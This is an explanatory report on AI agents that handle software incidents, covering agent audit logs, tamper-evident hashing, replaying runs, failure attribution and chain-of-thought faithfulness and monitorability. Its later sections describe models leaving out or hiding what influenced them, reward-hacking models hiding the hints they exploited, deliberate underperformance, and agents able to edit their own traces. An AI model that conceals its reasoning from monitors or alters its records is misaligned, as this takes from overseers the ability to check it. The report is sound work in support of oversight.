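All these teams want their agents to handle a fault better the second time. Kiro's agent has 107 written playbooks, called skills. It keeps only an index of them in its context and opens a playbook when a ticket matches. The team stores each correction from an engineer and adds it to every later session. Anthropic's testing team keeps a similar file of lessons, which Claude updates after each incident and reads before the next one.

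These methods can also preserve errors. Somarouthu reports that Kiro's program for saving lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Palcuie found that Claude writes readable drafts of postmortems (reports on what went wrong) but settles too quickly on a single root cause. A later agent that reads an unchecked draft may treat that guess as fact. Palcuie's team now has Claude mark uncertain points, and the report doesn't become official until a person has resolved all of them.

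Suppose a postmortem wrongly attributes the payment slowdown to the database. The next time payments are slow, the agent finds that postmortem, restarts the database and records another database incident. It now has two records that agree, both based on the first mistake. Saving the test results that supported each conclusion would let a reviewer find the error.

Zhao and colleagues found no evaluation of learning for any audited system, and no study reporting that a repeat incident took fewer resources to resolve. The teams may be right to trust their growing libraries of saved lessons, but they could test this with fairly little effort. A team could run the agent on replayed incidents with and without the lessons, leaving out any lesson written from the incident under test.

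### Whether engineers still need practice

Palcuie also worries about the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. New engineers no longer get the easy incidents they would have trained on. Senior engineers lose some of their motivation to prevent faults because the faults no longer wake them up.

Agents could leave engineers with little practice at handling incidents. For example, if four engineers share 120 incidents a year, each handles 30. If an agent takes over 90% of the incidents, each engineer handles three.

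Google takes nearly the opposite position. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the system's growth. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, prepare test data and supervise autonomous behaviour instead. This makes sense for routine work that agents do reliably, since few teams would benefit from restarting programs by hand to stay in practice.

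It is less convincing for unfamiliar incidents. AI Operator passes an incident to a person when it can't find the cause, so Google still needs people who can find it. Reading the agent's investigation will help, but not if the agent followed the wrong lead. A team that adopts these agents should probably give engineers regular exercises on a test system and let them diagnose some real, low-risk incidents before they see the agent's answer. The team could also use those real incidents to measure how often the agent and the engineer disagree.

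### Products on sale and their makers' figures

Companies can now buy agents for this work. The table covers four products, using their makers' descriptions and news reports.

| Product | Availability | Described actions | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent, successor to AWS DevOps Agent | Generally available, with networking and financial operations in preview | Reviews changes before release, investigates incidents and helps resolve them | Customers' reports from the DevOps Agent preview |
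| New Relic Autopilot | Connection to AWS DevOps Agent announced in December 2026 | Investigates incidents together with the AWS agent | The company's claim of faster resolution |
| Grafana Assistant Investigations | Part of Grafana's AI assistant | Collects evidence in parallel and recommends actions | A comparison on one incident |
| Claude Tag with Anthropic's on-call kit | Customers with a Team or Enterprise plan | Diagnoses and escalates incidents, with read-only access at first | Response times from Anthropic's own team |

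A product said to "resolve" incidents may rely on people to make the fix. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how DevOps Agent handles blocked network traffic. An alarm starts the agent, which reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network routes and recent changes, then presents a mitigation plan for review. AWS says on its developer blog that somebody still has to read the findings, then write, test and deploy the fix. A customer should check whether Ops Agent also requires this work before giving it broader credentials.

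New Relic extends its agents' reach by connecting them to the AWS DevOps Agent. According to TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement, New Relic's agents provide application telemetry and the AWS agent provides infrastructure information. This could save an engineer from switching between two consoles. But if one agent passes on a wrong conclusion without its evidence, the other cannot check it.

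AWS has published the most ambitious figures, saying that customers and partners who tried the preview of DevOps Agent reported up to 75% lower MTTR (mean time to resolution), 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. In Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), an AWS vice president claims that incidents end three to five times faster. This is consistent with the 75% reduction, which is equivalent to four times faster, but "up to" gives only the best case, not the average.

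The figures for investigations and whole incidents are harder to reconcile. If investigation takes up a share a of an incident, and the agent shortens it by a share c, the whole incident becomes shorter by

reduction = a × c

An 80% faster investigation could produce a 75% reduction by itself only if investigation took up 94% of the incident. In a one-hour payment incident with 25 minutes of investigation, the reduction would be only 33%. The agent may also speed up other steps, or the two figures may come from different customers. Either way, a buyer can't use the investigation figure to predict how much the product will reduce downtime.

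The 94% accuracy figure is also far above the benchmark results, where the best agents found the cause in roughly half to three quarters of cases. AWS's customers may have had easier incidents, or they may have accepted diagnoses that a strict test would reject. To interpret the figure, a buyer would need to know who determined the true cause and whether that person had already read the agent's answer.

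Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that its assistant found the root cause of an incident in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28. The cause was an AI-written database query that had passed review and worked in a test environment but broke the production database. The comparison covers only one incident, and the engineer spent most of the time working out whether a recent deployment was responsible. The engineer might have finished first on an incident with a more obvious cause.

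More frequent incidents can also cancel out faster recovery. If incidents become 10% shorter but 11% more frequent, total downtime stays about the same. New Relic reports that 78% of the leaders in its survey saw more incidents after deploying AI-generated code, though the company sells tools for this problem and some of the increase may reflect more releases.

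## What the record of an agent's actions shows

Suppose an agent rolled back the payment release last week, and an engineer who was away has to explain the rollback to the shop's managers. They want to know what the agent did, who or what authorised it, and why it acted. Each question needs different evidence. The deployment log can show that version 2.7.4 replaced 2.8.0 even if nobody can find out who allowed it. A stored approval can show that an engineer agreed to the rollback, but her reason may differ from the agent's reason for proposing it.

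An agent record is everything stored about a run, including the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls, their results and any approvals. It can be more complete than the record people leave. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that evidence of how engineers handled an incident is often scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, so Google built an AI system to assemble it into a timeline. Google's agents must log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action, and their confidence. The model writes the reasons itself, so their value depends on how accurately it can describe its own behaviour.

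### A sample record of the payment rollback

This invented record covers a run in which a person had to approve the change.

| Part of the record | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model version, harness 3.2 | Why |
| Instructions | Prompt version 41, with its full text | Why |
| Evidence retrieved | 15:02, memory on all copies of 2.8.0 rose from 1.1 to 3.7 GB between 14:00 and 15:00; 15:03, release history | Why |
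| Stated reason | "Version 2.8.0 leaks memory" | Why, according to the model |
| Identity | Agent `payment-ops`, run 318, started by the latency alert | Who or what acted |
| Approval | Engineer on call, 15:05, after seeing preview 77 | Who authorised it |
| Tool call | 15:06, `rollback_release`, payment, from 2.8.0 to 2.7.4 | What the agent did |
| Result | 15:09, all fifty copies replaced | What the agent did |
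| Health afterwards | 15:12, latency normal; 16:00, memory steady at 1.2 GB and queue empty | What effect it had |

The order of the entries can rule out some explanations for what the agent did. If the agent had opened the release history only after the rollback, that history could not have been its reason for acting. But opening the history first doesn't confirm that it was the reason, because the agent might have proposed the same rollback without reading it.

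The record of an approval needs to include the exact call the engineer approved, so that a reviewer can compare it with the call that ran. If the agent changed the target version after she saw the preview, it ran an action she had not authorised.

The evidence also has to be a copy of what the model received, because the monitoring system may later delete its detailed readings or replace them with averages, and a reviewer who repeats the query would then see something else. If the harness shortened earlier results to save space, the record should include the shortened version the model worked from. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping observations separate from inferences. The rise in memory is an observation, while the claim that 2.8.0 leaks memory is an inference that could be wrong.

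Even a record this full only partly explains why an agent acted as it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its saved state, and proposes that agents record their reasoning in a structured form. These records would be easier to search and compare, but they would still be the model's own account of its reasoning.

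### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A team that uses agents from several suppliers will want their records in one format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, is developing conventions for this. They extend its existing format for traces, in which each timed step is called a span. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span. Engineers can then use the same tools to examine a slow payment and the agent that investigated it.

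An agent's span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, along with the names of the model that the harness requested and the model that produced the response. The two model names can differ, as in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, where the example values are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613` for the response. A record with only the requested name might therefore not identify the model that chose the rollback.

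Much of the sample record would be missing under the default settings. The span for the rollback might contain only this:

```text
span name:              execute_tool rollback_release
gen_ai.operation.name:  execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:       rollback_release
gen_ai.tool.call.id:    call_318_09
```

According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a team has to opt in to recording a tool's arguments and results. If it doesn't, a reviewer could tell that an agent called a rollback function, for example, but not which service it rolled back or to which version. Under the conventions, programs should also leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive.

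This default is reasonable for a chatbot that handles customers' private messages, but for an agent that changes production, it removes the evidence a reviewer needs most. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry store the content separately, under tighter access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. The payment team could then let every engineer see the timing of the agent's calls but let only a few read the customer data in them.

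The version of the agent conventions that OpenTelemetry published on its main site listed no field for recording a person's approval. Teams can add their own fields, but other companies' software may not support them.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August. In November, *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) still listed their overall status as "Development", so field names may change. A team that keeps records for years should note which version of the conventions each record follows.

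Suppliers' own tools record similar events. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, traces model outputs, tool calls, safety checks and handoffs between agents by default. Amazon Bedrock returns a trace of the agent's steps with each response.

When each agent keeps its own log, a request is harder to trace across handoffs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes an IT operations system with five agents that log separately, so tracing one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier from agent to agent would make those logs straightforward to join.

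### Application traces, audit logs and operating-system monitoring

The traces described so far come from the harness or the application around the model. Two other kinds of record come from outside that software. A cloud provider's audit log lists the requests its services received and the account that made each one. Operating-system monitoring records the programs that ran on a machine, the files they opened and the network connections they made.

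Suppose the payment agent runs a script, `cleanup.sh`, that is meant to remove temporary files but also deletes the queue of unprocessed payments.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application trace | The model's request to run `cleanup.sh`, and the script's output | The deletion, if the script printed nothing about it |
| Cloud audit log | A request to delete the queue, with the account and time | The model's request, and why it ran the script |
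| Operating-system monitoring | The script starting, the files it removed and its connection to the queue service | The meaning of the encrypted request it sent over that connection |

An engineer who had only the trace might conclude that the cleanup went well. If she had only the audit log, she would know that the queue was gone but might suspect a colleague of deleting it. She needs all three records to connect the model's request to the deleted queue, and she can match their entries only if they share an identifier or their clocks agree closely. None of the records would contain the deleted payments.

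Each source also has gaps that depend on its settings or on where the agent runs. A team may keep traces for only a sample of runs. Cloud providers often log changes by default but not every read of stored data, so an agent could copy customer records without leaving a log entry. Operating-system monitoring isn't available to the customer when the agent runs on the provider's own machines.

If the agent can edit the files where the harness stores its trace, it could remove evidence by mistake or because it followed a malicious instruction. The cloud audit log is harder for the agent to alter, as long as its account doesn't have permission to change the logging.

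These sources show what happened much better than they show who authorised it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a span for an API call (a request from one program to another) need not identify the human objective behind it, the policy decision that allowed it, or the authority someone delegated to the agent. It also cites work showing that different delegations can leave identical logs. For example, a coordinating agent might start a payments repair because the on-call engineer asked for it, or by itself on a standing instruction. If it sends the payment agent the same request either way, the rollback looks the same in the logs.

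### Why an agent needs its own identity

The problem is worse if the agent uses an engineer's account. An audit log would then show that Maria rolled back the payment program at 15:06, whether she or the agent had done it. Either could be blamed for the other's mistake.

Google's policy of giving each agent its own identity avoids this confusion. Each agent must also prove its identity through strong authentication. During an incident, a separate identity lets an engineer cut off the agent without locking out the person whose account it would otherwise be using.

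In December 2026, AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents, an identity management service. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. If the payment agent starts one sub-agent to read memory use and another to carry out the rollback, the audit log should record their actions separately. The two sub-agents could also have different permissions. Managing these identities takes work, and ITPro cites a 2026 survey in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in the number of identities that don't belong to people.

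An agent's identity doesn't establish who gave the order, so the entry for the rollback should separately name the agent that acted and the person or rule it acted for. The record also needs the model and prompt versions, because `payment-ops` may run on a different model from one day to the next and behave differently under the same name and permissions.

### A log that reveals later changes

Someone with access to a log may alter it, perhaps to hide that nobody approved the rollback. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length value. Each entry's hash depends on its content and on the hash before it:

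h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>)

In a toy version, a number represents the content of each entry. The chain starts from h<sub>0</sub> = 0, and each h<sub>i</sub> is the remainder when 31 × h<sub>i−1</sub> + entry<sub>i</sub> is divided by 997. Someone later changes the approval entry from 85 to 86.

| Entry | Number for its content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
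| 1. Agent reads memory use | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Engineer approves the rollback | 85, later 86 | 893 | 894 |
| 3. Agent rolls back to 2.7.4 | 730 | 497 | 528 |
| 4. Memory is steady | 256 | 708 | 672 |

The change alters every hash from the second entry onwards. Anyone who saved the original final hash, 708, can recalculate the chain, get 672 instead, and know that somebody changed the log. The toy function is easy to cheat because other entries would also give 708. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

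The saved hash must be stored where an attacker can't change it. An administrator who controls the whole log could change the approval and recalculate every hash after it, so the chain would still be consistent. The administrator could also delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the team can send the latest hash every few minutes to a separate account, another company or a public log. Entries written since the last saved hash remain unprotected.

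If the chain matches the saved hash, no entries up to that point have been added, changed, removed or reordered since the team saved it. The entries may still be false or incomplete. A harness that wrote "engineer approved" when nobody had approved anything would produce a valid chain, and so would one that never logged the agent's shell commands. Comparing the log with records from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the cloud audit log, can reveal some of these errors and omissions.

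Hashing also works when the content is stored elsewhere. If the chain holds a hash of a customer's payment details instead of the details themselves, the team can later delete the details without breaking the chain. A reviewer could then no longer read what the agent saw, but could still check any surviving copy against the hash.

### Why replaying a run often fails

A reviewer can follow an agent's run step by step from a recording of the original results, but running the model again to see whether the agent makes the same decision is harder.

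The payment system now runs version 2.7.4, its memory use is flat, and the queue has drained, so an agent sent to investigate the incident now would find nothing wrong. The reviewer can give the model the recorded results instead of querying the live system. This works only as long as the model makes the same queries as the original agent. If the model checks the database, which the original agent never did, there is no recorded result to return.

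Language models can also respond differently to the same input, because they normally choose each token at random, according to calculated probabilities. Always selecting the most likely token removes this randomness, but small differences in rounding, which can depend on what else the server is processing, may still change the selection when two tokens are almost equally likely. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, but describe the same result as only "more likely" when the seed is the same. If an agent makes twelve decisions, and each has a 95% chance of being repeated in a replay, only 54% of replays will match the original from start to finish.

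The provider may also have retired the model, in which case nobody outside the provider can use it to rerun the recorded decisions. A newer model's decision would be weak evidence of why the old one acted. A team that needs to rerun old decisions can use a downloadable model and keep its exact files, though that model may be less capable.

Even restoring a saved copy of the system can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a program that followed fixed rules instead of a language model, so variation in a model's output could not affect the result. They saved a test environment in 24 states and ran the program from each one. When 5% of tool calls failed at random, the restored copy diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and when 20% failed, it diverged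 in 20.

The saved copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail, though they appeared complete because their hashes matched. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

Even before this correction, five restored copies of each state had agreed with one another, so a team that compares its replays only with each other could conclude that they are exact when all of them are wrong in the same way. Checking only the final score would not have revealed the problem either, because the program retried failed calls and every run ended with the same score despite earlier differences.

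### Finding the step that caused a failure

When an agent's run ends badly, reviewers want to know which step was to blame. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that step, or the component that took it. Suppose the payment agent makes things worse as follows:

1. It reads the latency alert.
2. It retrieves an old report that wrongly blamed the database for a similar slowdown.
3. It decides not to check memory use.
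4. It restarts the payment database, and all payments fail for three minutes.

The restart did the damage, but the cause may lie earlier. Researchers usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success:

e = min{i : correcting only step i makes the run succeed}

The decisive step is step 2 if the agent would have found the memory fault without the old report, or a later step if it would have restarted the database anyway. No step is decisive under this definition when either of two mistakes would have caused the failure on its own, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

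Most methods estimate e by giving the transcript to a language model and asking which step was at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve. If three agents each take ten steps, a random guess would name the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in thirty.

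*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) notes that the benchmark Who&When introduced this task in 2025. The best method in the benchmark's original tests named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. A method with that accuracy might direct the payment team to its diagnosis agent, but would usually identify the wrong step.

Newer methods give the language model more than the raw transcript. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, which turns tool descriptions and written policies into rules that a program can check, then lists each step that broke a rule. For the payment agent, a rule might forbid restarting a component before reading its measurements. The model can then base its judgement on these violations as well as the transcript. On 115 failed runs that people had labelled, AgentRx was 23.6% better than simple prompting at locating the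 failure and 22.9% better at attributing its root cause. These figures measure improvement over a baseline, not the share of failures that AgentRx gets right.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the internal values of the model that reads the transcript only weakly separate the steps that caused failures from the rest. They trained another program to transform those values into a form that separates the steps better.

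### Testing a label by rerunning the step

Labeling the cause of a failure from a transcript means guessing whether the run would have succeeded without that cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a careful reading of a completed run can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite a widely used list of 14 failure types, drawn from 150 runs, whose creators found that failures to verify results were also common in successful runs. If the payment agent often skips a check and usually succeeds, the skipped check may not explain the one time the agent failed.

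An analysis of attacks on agents found no clear difference in danger between harmful text that arrived through a service's response and harmful text that arrived through a local file, after adjusting for how often the benchmark's tasks used each route. About 85% of the successful attacks came through a service's response, but so did about 85% of the benchmark's tasks.

A direct way to test a suspected step is to restore the system to the moment before it, change only that step, and let the agent continue. In the payment example, a reviewer could run the agent from step 3 ten times with the old report in the model's input and ten times without it. If the agent finds the memory fault in nine runs without the report and two runs with it, the report probably mattered. If it finds the fault in nine runs either way, the original failure was mostly bad luck.

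Without the unchanged runs, chance can look like a cure. According to *Repairs for Whom?*, a method called DoVer accepts a correction if it succeeds in two of three replays. If the unchanged agent succeeds with probability p when someone runs it again, a useless correction passes this test with probability

3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>

For an agent that succeeds in 20% of reruns, that is about 10%. For one that succeeds in half of them, it is 50%.

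*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent redo a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Redoing an early step also redoes every step after it, so an early step can appear decisive when the real mistake came later. The method has a rule to correct for this, and it can divide responsibility among several steps that together caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its validation used only two artificial models of cause and effect, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

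Changing the history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If a reviewer deletes the database restart from the agent's history but leaves the database offline, the agent sees a failure with no explanation, and she can learn little about the original run from its next action. To test the restart, she has to use a copy of the system from before the restart.

Even the apparent source of a statement can affect the result of a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models received the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim when it was not presented as their own thought. A replay that copies the old database report word for word but presents it as the agent's own conclusion would therefore be a different test.

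Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one mistake, and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes across 26 benchmarks. The runs are good for testing attribution methods, but the inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than agents' own.

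Tests that restore a working system partway through a run and continue with the same agent are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers that analyse agents' failures. One model found a single paper that ran such a test, and the other found three. No paper on the rerunning methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss reports a measurement of how closely the restored system matched the original.

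The number of runs needed is one likely obstacle. Testing each of thirty steps with ten changed and ten unchanged runs would take 600 runs. If a transcript reader picked out the three most likely steps, this would fall to 60. Even that is too many for most small incidents, where an untested label is good enough to decide what to look at first. But a team should do the reruns before it rewrites the agent's instructions or withdraws a permission because of one supposed mistake.

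### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some operators will have a legal duty to keep records. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

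Most software maintenance agents probably fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, and exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity.

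An agent that manages fire protection in a cloud data centre or repairs a power grid's safety controls could fit this description, but one that rolls back an online shop's payment program doesn't. An agent that keeps a cloud provider's DNS running supports critical digital infrastructure without directly protecting anything physical, so it is harder to classify and its operator would need legal advice.

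The duties for systems on this list were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk AI built into certain products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies the purpose of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain. It doesn't expressly require the text of the model's input, the name of the person who approved an action, or a hash chain. An operator might therefore meet the requirement with logs that show what its agent did but are little help in finding out why.

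## How far an agent's own explanation can be trusted

The sample record of the payment rollback includes the agent's stated reason, "Version 2.8.0 leaks memory". A model wrote that sentence, and it could have written the same one if something else in its input had led it to the rollback, so the shop's managers can't assume that the sentence explains why the agent acted. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what determined the behaviour. An explanation can be true and still unfaithful. For example, version 2.8.0 may leak memory, but the agent may have chosen the rollback because an old incident report recommended one.

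### Explanations from before, after and long after the action

| Explanation | What the model works from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before an answer or action | The alert, instructions and results so far | It may leave out what tipped the decision, or justify a choice the model already favoured |
| Summary at the end of the run | The same material plus the actions, perhaps shortened by the harness | It may report plans as results, or claim checks that never ran |
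| Answer to a question days later | The question and whatever part of the record the harness supplies | It may give a sensible reason that played no part at the time |

Only the chain of thought can have helped cause the rollback. The model's earlier reasoning is part of its input as it generates each new token, so a sentence about rising memory can affect the tool call that follows. But most of the calculation behind each token never appears in the text. That calculation may favour a rollback as soon as the model processes the alert, and the model may then generate reasons that fit.

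When someone later asks an agent to explain a decision, the model has no memory of the calculations behind it, so it writes a new answer from the record, as a different model could. Suppose an engineer asks a week afterwards why the agent didn't just restart the payment program. The agent might reply that a restart would have helped for only 44 minutes. That is a good reason to prefer a rollback, but if it isn't in the original reasoning, the engineer has no evidence that the agent considered it at the time.

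### A wrong account of simple addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with its internal calculations. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

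Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation was wrong because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error, because the answer was right and the method the model described also works. Similarly, an operations agent's model was probably trained on many incident reports by engineers, so it can write a convincing one regardless of what led to its own decision.

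Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations and can test their findings by changing those calculations. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represented Texas and then answered Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using that step. In another test, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation.

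Nobody can yet routinely check a rollback this way. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's calculations, and that understanding what it captured took a few hours of human work even for prompts of tens of words. An agent investigating an incident may read many thousands of words. Customers who use a model through a provider's interface also have no access to the model's internals.

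### The hint experiment

Most tests of faithfulness change the model's input instead of looking inside it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
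4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The result is

faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the cue / cases in which the cue changed the answer

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put six kinds of cue in prompts, each hinting at an answer, and checked whether models acknowledged them in their reasoning. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When training had taught a model to exploit such cues for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

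Young repeated the experiment on 12 freely downloadable models with 498 questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. Rates for single models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with the models' size. The kind of cue mattered a lot:

| What the cue told the model | Share of changed answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
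| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two cues with the lowest rates resemble what a maintenance agent often reads, such as its own diagnosis of an earlier incident or a senior engineer's guess in a ticket. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a maintenance agent are presumably helpful, so it may rarely mention them.

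These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A different grading method raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same answers, so no single percentage applies to an agent in production.

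The experiment is still useful for deciding how much to read into silence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability p that an old incident report swayed the agent. If the agent would mention the report with probability f when it had an effect, and never otherwise, then after finding no mention she should lower her estimate to

p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

Silence lowers the estimate from 50% to 23% if f is 70%, but only to 43% if f is 25%. If f is 2%, as it might be for a helpful report, the estimate hardly changes.

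Young found a wider gap between the reasoning and the final answer. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompts only asked the model to select an answer, so it had little reason to list its influences in that answer. Either way, a team that stores only an agent's final message loses much of the evidence.

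### Separating a cue's effect from chance

A model may also switch answers by chance, and then its reasoning has no influence to acknowledge. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI deals with this. It runs the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, then calculates

effect = p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>

where p<sub>1</sub> is the rate of the behaviour with the change and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Suppose someone reruns the payment agent with and without the old database report, as in failure attribution, and it blames the database in 18 of 30 runs with the report and in 3 of 30 without it. The effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the report probably accounts for about 15 of the 18 wrong diagnoses. The agent would have made the other three anyway.

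Small samples can still mislead. If a cue has no effect, about half of the measured effects will be above zero by chance. OpenAI once tested a model whose reasoning seemed to reveal deliberate underperformance less well late in training. Guan and colleagues found that by then the test had mostly been counting ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a cue has an effect and the other 40% to measure how well the reasoning reveals it.

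*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard test questions, without artificially inserted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, an agent might answer yes when asked whether the database slowed down before the payment program, and yes again in a separate run when asked whether the payment program slowed down first. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

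### When written reasoning is informative

An engineer can still learn a lot from incomplete reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write intermediate results as text and read them back in. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the chain of thought, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human language.

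On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning but don't need to. Deciding to restart a slow program takes very little reasoning, so an agent could do it for a reason it never writes down. Comparing memory use across two versions to rule out extra traffic as the cause probably takes several written steps. If an agent claims to have made that comparison but its written reasoning shows no sign of it, an engineer should be suspicious. Even on a hard task, the text may omit other reasoning that mattered.

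OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, or how well an observer can predict something about an agent's behaviour from the available evidence. Guan and colleagues use long multiplication to show how this differs from faithfulness. A model that doesn't write "2 × 2 = 4" has left out part of its calculation, but a reader who knows that fact can still follow the rest. Similarly, the payment agent doesn't need to write that fifty copies of a program use more memory than one.

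OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports results from 13 evaluations in which a second model tried to detect, for example, whether an agent had cheated or used a hint. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally helped. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues found that leading models' reasoning on hard tests was easy to follow and contained most of what a person would need to reach the same answer. That makes the reasoning useful for checking an answer, but it doesn't prove that the model reached the answer that way.

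Questioning an agent afterwards can help if it still has the original material. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" while their earlier reasoning was still in context. The second model detected more when it could read the new reasoning these questions prompted, and improved less when it saw only the new answers. These preliminary results suggest that an engineer with questions about the rollback should ask them in the original session, before the harness discards anything, and keep the agent's reasoning as well as its reply.

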